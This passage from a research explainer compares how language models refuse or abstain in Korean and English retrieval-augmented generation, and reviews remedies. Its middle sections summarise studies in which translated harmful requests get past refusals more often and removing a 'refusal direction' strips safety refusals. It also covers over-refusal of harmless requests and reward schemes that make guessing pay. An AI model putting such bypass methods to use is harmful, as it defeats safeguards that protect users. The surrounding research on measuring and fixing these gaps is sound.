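The six models' scores differ by up to 7 points on answering but by up to 25 on abstaining. DeepSeek-V4 Flash had the lowest abstention score, although it came first among eight models on KoBALT, a test of Korean linguistics in the same report. SK Telecom made both the six-model test and the leading model, A.X K2, so an independent comparison would be better evidence for the ranking. Even without A.X K2, the abstention scores vary widely.

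The models answered the main questions without retrieved passages, but for the last column they also received a document that supported a wrong answer. Every model's score fell, and Qwen3.5's fell almost to zero. SK Telecom treats this as a weakness to fix, but a very low score could also come from strict grounding, since a RAG system that must use only its passages is supposed to follow them. A housing office that supplies official statutes may want that behaviour, while a service that searches the open web needs a model that questions doubtful documents.

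## Why would a model behave differently in Korean?

Llama-3.3-70B refused far less readily in the Korean half of CReSt than in the English half. In NoMIRACL, two smaller models were worse in Korean at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At least four causes could explain such differences, and each implies a testable prediction.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
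|---|---|
| Korean text takes up more units of input | English results drop to the Korean level when English inputs are padded to the same length |
| The model recalls different facts in each language | The gap disappears when the documents contain only invented facts |
| Developers taught refusal mostly in English | Refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions rise or fall together in Korean |
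| The model handles Korean partly through English-like internal states | A program that detects missing evidence in the model's internal numbers for English also works for Korean |

### Korean text in smaller pieces

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. To build a common kind of tokenizer, developers start with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while many Korean words are split into several.

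The sentence "A move-in report is due within 14 days." has 39 characters, while its Korean equivalent, "전입신고는 14일 이내에 해야 합니다.", has only 21. But in the usual encoding, a Hangul syllable takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so the Korean sentence needs 49 bytes and the English one 39. These invented splits show how the number of tokens depends on the sample.

| Sentence and tokenizer | Split | Tokens |
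|---|---|---|
| English | A · move · - · in · report · is · due · within · 14 · days · . | 11 |
| Korean, with little Korean in the sample | 전 · 입 · 신 · 고 · 는 · 14 · 일 · 이 · 내 · 에 · 해 · 야 · 합니다 · . | 14 |
| Korean, with much more Korean in the sample | 전입 · 신고 · 는 · 14 · 일 · 이내 · 에 · 해야 · 합니다 · . | 10 |

Real models still seem to need more tokens for Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which tests how 14 recent models handle harmful requests, reports that Korean replies had fewer characters than English ones but more tokens. The replies averaged 3,574 characters in English and 1,651 in Korean, not counting spaces, so each Korean character must have taken more than twice as many tokens as an English one. In the example sentence, one Korean character corresponds to about 1.9 English characters, so the same content would take at least 15% more tokens in Korean. This is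 a rough estimate, because other sentences would give a different conversion rate.

Longer inputs cost more and can exceed a model's limit, in which case some text must be cut. They also put more text between the question and the sentence that answers it. However, a 15% increase is small for a typical RAG system. If ten English passages take 5,000 tokens, the Korean versions would take about 5,750. In ONERULER, models did well in most languages at 8,000 tokens, and large gaps between languages appeared only in much longer texts.

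ONERULER also gives a reason to doubt that input length is the main cause. Switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered scores by 17 to 20 points, even though the text to be searched stayed the same. A few sentences of Korean instructions barely lengthen a 64,000-token input.

The results in CReSt support the same conclusion. The Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer and received the same passages, but recorded refusal accuracy was 19 points lower in Korean than in English for the 7B model and 6 points lower for the 32B model. A larger model may handle long inputs better, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the effect of changing the instructions.

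Splitting could still cause harm that has little to do with length. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for 신고를 ("report" marked as the object) but splits 신고는 ("report" marked as the topic) in two. If the question uses one form and the passage uses the other, the model receives the same noun as different tokens, which may make the two harder to match. To measure this, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their tokenizers.

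### Facts that a model recalls in only one language

A model remembers many facts from its training text and can answer from these instead of the retrieved passages. If the passages leave out the deadline for a move-in report, a model that remembers the 14-day limit may state it instead of refusing. Such an answer is ungrounded, and it is also wrong if the model remembers an outdated version of the rule.

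*KoSimpleQA* shows how much this memory can depend on the language of the question. Korean annotators wrote 938 short questions on Korean subjects, such as the depth of the deepest point in South Korean waters (2,985 metres). The researchers, from Naver Cloud and Seoul National University, machine-translated the questions and answers into English, with one round of human checking. The models received no passages, and GPT-4o marked each reply as right, wrong or not attempted.

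| Model | Right, Korean → English | Not attempted, Korean → English | Wrong, Korean → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B (Naver) | 31.6% → 8.5% | 6.1% → 44.9% | 62.3% → 46.7% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B (Kakao) | 27.7% → 10.6% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 71.0% → 86.1% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% → 27.6% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 71.7% → 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.6% → 27.2% | 0.2% → 40.5% | 84.1% → 32.4% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.5% → 14.5% | 1.0% → 1.6% | 88.5% → 83.9% |

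The two Korean companies' models lost most of their correct answers when the questions were translated into English. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the losses, because Gemma did about equally well in both languages and Llama answered many more questions correctly in English.

The ranking of models also changed with the subject matter. SimpleQA is a similar test in English, and its questions lean towards the English-speaking world. Among the largest models of each family, Llama 3.1-70B came first on SimpleQA and HCX SEED-14B came eighth. On the Korean questions in KoSimpleQA, HCX came first and Llama sixth.

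How often a model declined to answer did not simply depend on how much it knew. HCX and Llama both declined more than 40% of the questions in English and very few in Korean, although HCX knew more in Korean and Llama knew more in English. Of the 21 models that answered without extended reasoning, 18 declined more often in English, most of them by less than 3 percentage points. This looks more like a tendency to decline in English than a response to missing knowledge.

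Llama benefited from declining some questions in English. It correctly answered 46% of the questions it attempted in English, compared with 16% in Korean, where it attempted almost all of them.

CReSt left open whether Llama really refused less in Korean or only refused in words that the marking program didn't recognise. KoSimpleQA tested Llama 3.1-70B, a close relative of the model in CReSt, and used a model judge instead of searching for a fixed English sentence. Llama almost never refused in Korean under this judge, which suggests a real change in behaviour. However, KoSimpleQA counts a false claim that no records exist as a wrong answer, so it would miss Korean refusals phrased that way.

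Some knowledge that a model seems to lack in one language is only hard for it to access. When HCX wrote out its reasoning, its correct answers rose from 8.5% to 15.3% in English and from 31.6% to 34.0% in Korean. The researchers conclude that reasoning reduces the gap in knowledge between languages. But HCX also almost entirely stopped declining to answer in English, and its wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 84.1%, which would outweigh the gain for a housing office.

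KoSimpleQA does not show what happens when a model's memory and the retrieved passages disagree. In SK Telecom's Korean test, one document supporting a wrong answer lowered every model's score, so a passage can override memory. To compare the languages, a researcher could change "14 days" to "21 days" in matching Korean and English passages and count how often each model still answers "14 days".

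Two results suggest that memory is not the main cause of the differences in refusal. The planted numbers in ONERULER are invented, so a model cannot remember them, yet scores still changed with the language of the instructions. In CReSt, Llama probably knew more about the subjects of the English documents than about those of the Korean ones. If memory were the main cause, Llama should have answered unanswerable questions more often in English, but it did so more often in Korean.

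### Refusal taught mostly in English

After a model has learned to continue text, its developers train it on examples of good replies, including some that decline a request. If most of those examples are in English, the model may not learn to refuse as reliably in Korean. It would then refuse both answerable and unanswerable questions less often in Korean, as the marking program recorded for Llama in CReSt.

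The best evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 languages and counted how often three small open models answered them.

| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 7.9% |

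For all three models, only Yoruba had a higher rate than Korean. This is surprising because there is much more Korean text online than Yoruba text, and it suggests that the amount of ordinary text in a language does not determine how well refusal carries over to it.

Models that accept speech also vary in how often they refuse harmful requests in Korean. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, tested eight of them with questions and requests in synthetic speech. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 48.7% of harmful requests in English but 5.7% in Korean, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell from 98.9% to 48.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni and Raon-Speech largely kept their refusals, at 95.9% and 87.3% in Korean.

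These drops may partly reflect poor comprehension, because a model that does not understand a spoken request cannot identify it as one to refuse. Audio Flamingo 3's overall score fell from 41.6 on the English test to 18.8 on the Korean test, and MiniCPM-o's fell from 76.1 to 39.5. The fixed rules used to identify refusals could also have missed some with unusual Korean wording.

ROK-FORTRESS found a change in the opposite direction. Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built it from 1,235 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject, which makes it possible to count needless refusals. About half of the requests refer to a particular country. Native speakers prepared these in four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in each language.

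| Language and setting | Harmful requests refused, closed models | Harmful requests refused, open models | Harmless requests refused, closed models | Harmless requests refused, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American or no setting | 61.2% | 23.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean, American or no setting | 65.9% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 25.4% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
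| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

Both groups of models refused more in Korean, whether or not the request was harmful. A Korean setting had a similar effect. When language and setting were both Korean, the closed models refused 14.7% of harmless requests, twice the rate for requests in English with an American setting. A test that translated the English requests but kept the American setting would have missed about half of that increase.

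The formulas for discrimination (*d′*) and threshold (*c*) also work here if harmful requests replace unanswerable questions. For the closed models, switching from English to Korean in the top two rows lowers *c* from 0.60 to 0.40 and *d′* from 1.76 to 1.62. For the open models, *c* falls from 1.21 to 1.10 while *d′* stays at about 0.9. Most of the change is therefore a greater readiness to refuse. Lee and colleagues also attribute part of the result to a general shift towards refusal. These rates combine several models, so individual models could have changed in opposite directions.

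The wording of the requests strongly affected the results. The original requests were elaborate, and people had refined them in English against American models, so translation may have weakened their effect. When Lee and colleagues reduced them to one or two plain sentences, the models split into groups.

| Models | Difference in harmful requests answered, English minus Korean |
|---|---|
| Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +4.5 points |
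| Five open models from outside Korea, including Llama 4 and Qwen3 | −6.0 points |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | +15.0 points |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | +7.1 points |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | Close to zero |

A positive number means that the model answered fewer harmful requests in Korean. The foreign open models were less strict in Korean than in English, as in Wang and colleagues' test, while the Korean companies' models were at least as strict in Korean. This fits the idea that the language of refusal training matters. The closed models' results need further explanation. Their developers may have trained them on plenty of Korean refusals, or the models may treat Korean as a sign of risk, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

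### Does a habit of refusing harm carry over to missing evidence?

A model can refuse a harmful request mainly by identifying what the user wants to do, but to refuse for lack of evidence, it has to compare the question with every passage and find that none answers it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection inside three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer of processing, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for requests that call for a refusal, averaged them again for ordinary requests, and subtracted one average from the other. If **x** is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, then

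**r** = mean of **x** for requests to refuse − mean of **x** for ordinary requests

The result, **r**, is called a refusal direction. The researchers calculated one for each of 11 sets of requests, including violent or hateful requests, requests with missing details, questions with no definite answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. When they removed the safety direction from the models' internal numbers, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other groups.

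The different kinds of refusal also have something in common. Strengthening almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 sets turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers.

Results on harmful requests therefore offer a hint about Korean RAG, but they are a poor basis for predicting rates. They are probably a better guide to a model's general readiness to refuse, which the shared part of the directions seems to control, than to its ability to notice a missing fact. Even this is uncertain, because none of the 11 sets consisted of questions whose supplied passages lack the answer. The closest were requests with missing details, such as a question about "the report" that does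 not say which report.

### English-like states inside the model

A model might convert a Korean question into something close to its internal representation of the same question in English, work with that, and produce Korean only near the end. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models trained mostly on English appeared to use English as an intermediate step. If so, models could apply much of what they learned in English to Korean questions, but they could also make errors where the conversion is poor.

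Wang and colleagues tested this for refusal of harmful requests by calculating a refusal direction from English requests and removing it while models processed other languages. The models then answered far more harmful requests in every language, including Korean. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with models answering around 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language. If English had a special role, its direction should have worked better across languages than the others did. The results are stronger evidence for a state shared by many languages than for a specifically English one.

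In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found limits to this sharing. The model ordinarily answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Removing the English direction raised all four rates to at least 97%, and the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well on most of the languages. But removing the Bashkir direction raised the English rate only from 4.9% to 5.9%. A language in which the model hardly refuses does not seem to yield a usable direction.

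Ivanova did not test Korean. In Wang and colleagues' test, models answered 8% to 29% of harmful requests in Korean, so Korean looks much more like Belarusian than like Bashkir, although the two studies used different models. Ivanova also tested only one model, which is weak support for a general rule.

A shared direction does not guarantee equal performance, because the two kinds of request may lie closer together along it in one language. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each item is to its own group and to the other group:

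*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is an item's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* its average distance from the items in the other group. Scores near 1 mean two tight and separate groups, and scores near 0 mean that the groups overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. They do not give a figure for Korean.

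Wang and colleagues conclude that this weaker separation is a key reason models answer more harmful requests outside English. The scores only partly support this conclusion. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), but it answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Ivanova's scores match behaviour better, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.07 or less in Tajik and Bashkir.

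Evidence from other tasks also suggests that models partly share internal representations across languages. In Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' study of unsolvable maths problems, one probe used across English, French and Greek was about as good at detecting missing facts as separate probes for each language. But in KoSimpleQA, HCX recalled nearly four times as many facts in Korean as in English. If the model had converted every question into the same internal form, its scores in the two languages should have been much closer.

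### A shift in threshold or a loss of discrimination?

The difference between threshold and discrimination is easier to picture using the idea of a direction. Suppose a model places every question on a line, with a spread of 1 within each group, and refuses any that land above 1. Here are three invented cases.

| Case | Average position, answerable | Average position, unanswerable | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | *d′* | *c* |
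|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Korean, both groups lower | −1 | 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Korean, groups closer together | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 1 | 0 |

If developers taught refusal mostly in English, a model could refuse both groups less often in Korean while still separating them equally well, as in the second row. This explanation best fits Llama in CReSt, where refusals of both kinds fell sharply, and KoSimpleQA's results for a close relative of Llama support it. It doesn't fit every model, because Mistral in NoMIRACL and the closed models in ROK-FORTRESS refused more readily in Korean. To explain those results too, the same kind of cause would have to make some models refuse less and others more.

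Weaker internal separation corresponds to the third row and is a natural explanation for the lower *d′* of both models in NoMIRACL. Extra tokens could also lower *d′* by making the relevant sentence harder to find or match, but the passages in NoMIRACL are short, so length alone probably has little effect.

Remembered facts would produce a different pattern. They mainly make a model more likely to answer when the passages lack the answer, and should not make it refuse more when the passages contain it. If refusal accuracy fell from 80% to 60% while over-refusal stayed at 10%, *d′* would drop from 2.12 to 1.53 and *c* would rise from 0.22 to 0.51. A tester could easily mistake these two changes for separate problems. Llama's over-refusal rate in CReSt also fell, which would not be expected from memory alone.

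CReSt's results allow more than one cause, even for Llama. If its second English result is the more accurate one, Llama was also worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones in Korean, and a change in how readily it refuses would explain only part of the difference. Researchers can inspect Llama's internal numbers, so they could settle this by placing matching Korean and English questions along such a line and checking whether the answerable and unanswerable groups both shifted in Korean or moved closer together.

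## What reduces the gap?

A developer can change how a RAG system searches, which passages the model receives, or how the model behaves. Most published remedies are meant to produce more correct answers. Researchers tested only one of the remedies in this table for its effect on refusals, and that test was in English. They tested none for their effect on citations.

| Where it acts | Remedy | What the tests measured | Evidence for Korean |
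|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Train the retriever on mixed-language examples | Rank of the right passages | Separate results |
| Search | Combine Korean and English versions of the question | Rank, answer accuracy | Separate results |
| Passages | Translate the question or the passages | Answer accuracy, answer language | Mostly averages that include Korean |
| Passages | Attach a quality score to each translation | Answer accuracy | Separate results |
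| Model | Train on well-grounded Korean and English answers | Grounding, helpfulness | Separate results |
| Model | Reward right answers across languages | Answer accuracy, answer language | Averages that include Korean |
| Model | Train on sufficient and insufficient evidence | Refusal, over-refusal, answer accuracy | None |

### Training the retriever on both languages

A technician who asks in Korean about an English lift manual needs a retriever that can match text across the two languages. In *Improving Korean-English Cross-Lingual Retrieval*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2025) trained four retrievers on artificial questions covering 910 library subjects. Each question came with a passage that answers it and six similar passages that don't. Every text existed in both Korean and English, so they could compare different language mixes while keeping the content the same.

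The retrievers' scores are nDCG@10 values, which are higher when the right passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. If a question has one right passage, the score is 100 / log₂(rank + 1), or 100 for first place, 63 for second and 50 for third. The table gives averages over two tests for Multilingual-E5-Large.

| Training | Korean question, English documents | English question, Korean documents | Korean question, Korean documents |
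|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Korean question, English right passage, Korean wrong ones | 81.4 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| Korean question, all passages English | 81.1 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| The same, merged with the original retriever | 81.7 | 88.8 | 87.7 |

In the second row, the right passage is always in English and the wrong ones are always in Korean. The retriever can therefore learn to favour passages in a different language from the query instead of passages that match its meaning, which makes it worse at searching Korean documents. When all the passages are in English, the retriever can't use language to tell them apart and has to compare their content.

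Merging takes each of the retriever's internal numbers and averages its values from before and after training. It recovered the small loss on Korean documents and kept the gain on English ones. It requires almost no computation beyond the training, although a developer must process the whole document collection again with the new retriever.

The training raised BGE-M3's score on English documents by only about one point, from 80.0 to 81.2. Each test also searched documents in a single language, so the results don't show whether the training helps when passages in two languages compete in the same ranking. Amiraz and colleagues found that retrievers struggled mainly in that situation, with Arabic and English passages.

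### Asking in two languages at once

DELTA, a method from Park and colleagues, changes the question without changing the retriever. One language model translates the question into English, and another adds likely article titles, alternative names and a short hint about the place. DELTA combines all of this into a single query.

It also repeats parts of the query to give them more weight. If the model classifies the question as culture-specific, the Korean version appears up to three times, depending on the model's confidence in that classification. Otherwise the English version appears twice and the Korean version once. A question about Korean move-in reports would probably be classified as culture-specific, while one about lift brakes probably would not.

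These are the MKQA scores, in character 3-gram recall.

| Model | Korean question | Translated into English | DELTA, Korean question | DELTA, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 40.1 | 54.6 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.9 |

DELTA appears to close the gap almost completely for two of the models, but there is reason to doubt this. With Qwen3, its scores in seven languages, including Arabic, German and Thai, all fall between 62.4 and 63.3, whereas the original questions gave scores from 37.5 to 63.8 in the same languages. The scores may be this close because the models answered in English and Park and colleagues compared the answers with English references. The published prompt asks for answers in the user's language, but the accompanying description refers to concise English outputs. If the answers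 were in English, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models answer in Korean.

The search results don't depend on the language of the answer. Across those seven languages, DELTA found a correct passage for 1,235 of 16,828 questions where the English translation had found none. Half of these passages ranked fifth or better. But this count leaves out questions where the translation succeeded and DELTA failed, so the net gain could be smaller.

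Park and colleagues also tested whether retrieval helps. Qwen3-235B scored 27.54 on the Korean questions without passages and 42.29 with them, a gain of 14.75 points. Gemini gained 4.2 points and DeepSeek 8.8. These figures measure the effect of retrieval, not of DELTA, whose reported score is much higher.

DELTA can also misdirect a search. For the question "who is the president during the Korean War", it added South Korean titles and found Syngman Rhee. The dataset's answer is Truman and Eisenhower because the questions were originally American, though someone in Seoul might well have meant Rhee.

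### Translating the question or the passages

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) compared four ways of combining search with translation. The table shows average MKQA scores, again in character 3-gram recall, across 12 languages including Korean and English.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Command-R | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 38.3 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
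| Search only in the question's language | 49.5 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| Translate the question, search only in English | 50.2 | 42.1 | 43.9 |
| Search in all languages | 55.7 | 57.0 | 53.5 |
| Search in all languages, translate the passages into English | 58.0 | 59.3 | 57.4 |

Searching all the languages instead of one added 6 to 10 points, and translating the passages added another 2 to 4. Translating them with GPT-4o instead of Google Translate raised a separate measure of accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

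In one Korean example, Llama-3-8B was asked who made the song "Barbie Girl". It credited Mozart and some pop producers when the passages were in Korean and English, but correctly named the group Aqua when everything was in English. GPT-4o answered correctly even with the mixed passages.

It is less clear that translation into English helps Korean users in general. For the Korean questions, about 66% of the retrieved passages were already in Korean and 24% were in English. Most of the translation was therefore from Korean into English, and the model then had to write its answer in Korean. When Park and colleagues tested the same set-up on their three models, the Korean score fell by 2.0 points for Qwen3, stayed level for Gemini and rose by 5.6 points for DeepSeek.

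Translating a question takes little work, but the translation can miss the official term that a Korean document uses. Translating passages takes more work for every question, unless the collection is stable enough for the developer to translate it once in advance.

### How a translation error becomes a grounded but false answer

Suppose the Korean translation of an English guide drops the "not" from "The fine does not apply if the resident had good cause." The model then tells a Korean user that people with good cause must pay, and cites the passage. The citation points to the right document, and a judge that compares the answer with the translation will mark it as supported, although the answer contradicts the English original.

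Rewriting a translation to make it smoother can cause an even worse error. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (Moon, Kim and Verma, 2025) describes a Korean question about the death of a man named Gwisil Boksin. The search returned a passage saying that Rumer Godden died on 8 November 1998. A model rewrote the translated passage to fit the question and attributed that date to Gwisil Boksin. The answering model then repeated the error.

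Moon and colleagues checked 1,855 passages from this rewriting method by hand. In 214 of them (11.5%), the rewriting had added a name, place or date that was in the question but not in the original passage. Such an addition can make an unanswerable question look answerable, so rewriting could also stop a model from refusing when it should.

A developer can catch these errors by keeping the original passage and checking the final answer against it. Showing users a link to the original also helps, but only if they can read its language.

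### Scoring each translation

Moon and colleagues' own method, QTT-RAG, translates foreign passages into Korean without rewriting them. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compares each translation with the original and scores its meaning, grammar and fluency from 0 to 5. The answering model receives these scores with the passages and is instructed to rely first on passages originally in Korean, then on the highest-scoring translations.

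The table gives average scores for six models of 2.4 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from their separate Korean results.

| Treatment of foreign passages | MKQA, translated questions | XOR-TyDi QA, native Korean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 31.0 | 37.4 |
| Translated into Korean | 31.1 | 38.5 |
| Translated and rewritten | 33.1 | 35.9 |
| Translated, with low-scoring ones removed | 32.5 | 39.3 |
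| Translated, with scores attached | 36.6 | 40.8 |

Every model did best with the scores attached. Park and colleagues also found that QTT-RAG raised the Korean scores of their three larger models by 4 to 7 points compared with untranslated passages.

The gain on MKQA is surprisingly large, given that translation alone added only 0.1 points and only 23% of the passages were translations, or about one in every five-passage input. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, which also tell the model to answer briefly and only in Korean. Similar changes to the instructions raised Command-R's Korean score by ten points in Chirkova and colleagues' experiments. Running QTT-RAG with its scores shuffled would show how much they contribute.

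A low score for meaning could alert a model to the missing "not" in the example about the fine, but only if the scoring model detects the error. The translation might still get full marks for grammar and fluency. The method also requires translating and scoring each foreign passage, and it has no effect when all the passages are already in Korean.

### Training on well-grounded answers

Translation can't help much when a housing office's questions and documents are already in Korean. The model itself may then need training. *Kanana* (Bak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the South Korean company Kakao trained a bilingual model with 9.8 billion parameters.

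Kakao had a model write questions and answers about good Korean and English documents. Kakao filtered out question-answer pairs with low grounding scores and used a model judge to help improve weak answers. It first trained the 9.8B model to imitate the remaining answers, then trained it on pairs of better- and worse-grounded answers to the same question (direct preference optimisation). It then merged the result with the original model.

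To test the model in Korean, people wrote 115 tasks with passages and reference answers. The English column comes from a different test, FACTS.

| Stage | Korean grounding | Korean helpfulness | English grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| After imitation | 59.3 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| After preference training | 65.3 | 52.7 | 63.1 |
| After merging | 57.4 | 57.3 | 53.1 |

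Training doubled the Korean grounding score but made the answers less helpful. Merging restored the helpfulness but lowered the grounding score by 8 points. Kakao reports that the final model reached 91.4% of GPT-4o's grounding score, which doesn't mean that the documents supported 91.4% of its answers. The ratio implies that GPT-4o scored about 63, slightly below the model's score before merging.

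The 25-point gain in Korean is large, even for a test with only 115 tasks. The English score rose by 12 points, but the two tests are too different to show that the gap between the languages narrowed. Kakao did not measure refusals separately, so a model could have improved its grounding without getting better at refusing when an answer is missing.

### Rewarding right answers across languages

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A common version compares several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) puts answers to the same question in different languages into one group.

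Suppose the Korean answers to a question usually score about 30, and one scores 40. That answer looks good when compared only with other Korean answers. But if it is grouped with an English answer that scores 90 and a French answer that scores 80, it is well below the group average of 70. Training then makes such an answer less likely and pushes the model towards the approach that worked in the other languages.

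The model also learns when to search. Its first search covers documents in the question's language, the second covers all other languages, and later searches use English. Training the model is expensive, and the extra searches make some questions slower and more expensive to answer.

For Qwen3-8B, the average MKQA score rose from 34.8 with ordinary RAG to 63.2, and the share of replies in the right language rose from 74.2% to 99.4%. On XOR-TyDi QA, the average score rose from 31.8 to 48.9. A multilingual version of an earlier reinforcement learning method scored 50.8 on MKQA and 38.5 on XOR-TyDi QA. These averages don't show how much Korean gained. Korean was among the training languages for XOR-TyDi QA but not for MKQA.

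There is a risk for refusals in how this method calculates its reward:

reward = max(0, match with the stored answer − penalty for similar wrong answers)

A refusal normally matches almost none of the stored answer and gets a reward of about 0. A wrong guess can't score below 0 and a lucky guess scores higher, so the model has nothing to gain from refusing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell during a similar stage of training in Tülu 3. Fairer training would include unanswerable questions and reward the model for refusing them.

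The scoring could also put Korean at a disadvantage within a mixed group, because character 3-gram recall penalises spelling differences more heavily in Korean than in English.

### Training on insufficient evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained a model directly on when to answer and when to refuse. They gave each question four sets of passages. For the question about the deadline and fine for a move-in report, the sets might be:

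1. passages about identity cards and health insurance;
2. a passage with the 14-day deadline but not the fine;
3. passages with both the deadline and the fine;
4. the same passages plus one about changes of address for health insurance.

The model should refuse with the first two sets and answer with the last two. For each set *i*, training uses the score

*sᵢ* = log *p*(start of the answer) − log *p*(refusal)

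where *p* is the probability the model gives to each output. The score is positive when the model favours answering. Training pushes it well below zero for the second set and well above zero for the third, so the model learns to respond to the fact that makes the difference.

Sato and colleagues compared this with three other ways of training Qwen2.5-3B, using 2,400 questions from English datasets. The *d′* values in the last column come from their published percentages.

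| Training | Evidence insufficient: refused | Evidence just sufficient: not answered | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets, with the score | 93.4% | 16.7% | 2.47 |
| Special refusal token | 92.5% | 7.0% | 2.92 |
| Sure-or-unsure labels | 90.4% | 43.0% | 1.48 |
| Answerable examples only | 0% | 0% | – |

The new method switched from refusing to answering at exactly the right set most often, in 80.7% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the special refusal token. However, the refusal token separated the two kinds of evidence better overall. In a separate test on unanswerable questions, the two methods gave unsupported answers 9.5% and 10.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% after training on answerable examples only. Including insufficient evidence in training therefore mattered much more than the new score did.

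Refusal training can also make a model unreliable. A model trained with sure-or-unsure labels kept a stable preference for answering in only 45.6% of cases after it received extra passages, even though those passages still contained the answer. Even the two best methods refused about 23% of ordinary answerable questions.

All of this work was in English and used one small model and one training run. A Korean version would need sets of Korean passages. It would also need to test for both kinds of error, to rule out a change in threshold like the one Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found in a model adapted to Greek.

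### A separate refusal threshold for each language

If a model refuses too rarely in Korean but still distinguishes well between questions the retrieved passages answer and questions they don't, a developer can correct this by changing the refusal threshold, without further training. The system needs a score for how likely the passages are to lack the answer, and it refuses whenever that score is above the threshold. Calibration by language means choosing the threshold separately for Korean and English.

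The invented model places questions on a line and refuses any above 1. In English, it refuses 15.9% of the answerable questions and 84.1% of the unanswerable ones. The table shows how moving the cut-off would change the refusal rates in its two Korean cases.

| Korean scores | Cut-off | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups lower (averages −1 and 1) | 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
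| | 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Groups closer together (averages 0.5 and 1.5) | 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| | 0.5 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| | 1.5 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

When both groups score lower in Korean, moving the cut-off from 1 to 0 gives exactly the English error rates. When the groups' scores are closer together, the developer can match the English refusal accuracy or the English over-refusal rate, but not both. Matching both requires a better signal, perhaps from better passages or from training on examples with insufficient evidence. Some prompts may also help, as splitting questions into smaller ones did for GPT-4o in the English half of CReSt.

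In CReSt, Llama-3.3-70B had a *d′* of 0.58 in Korean and refused 7% of the unanswerable questions. Calibrating it by moving its threshold to the English level would raise this share to about 31%, with an over-refusal rate of about 14%, nearly the same as in English. Calibration could make Llama equally reliable in the two languages, but it would still not be reliable enough to use. To refuse 80% of the unanswerable Korean questions, it would also have to refuse about 60% of the answerable ones.

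If Llama's low rate comes partly from refusals that the marking program missed, the developer should correct the program before touching the threshold.

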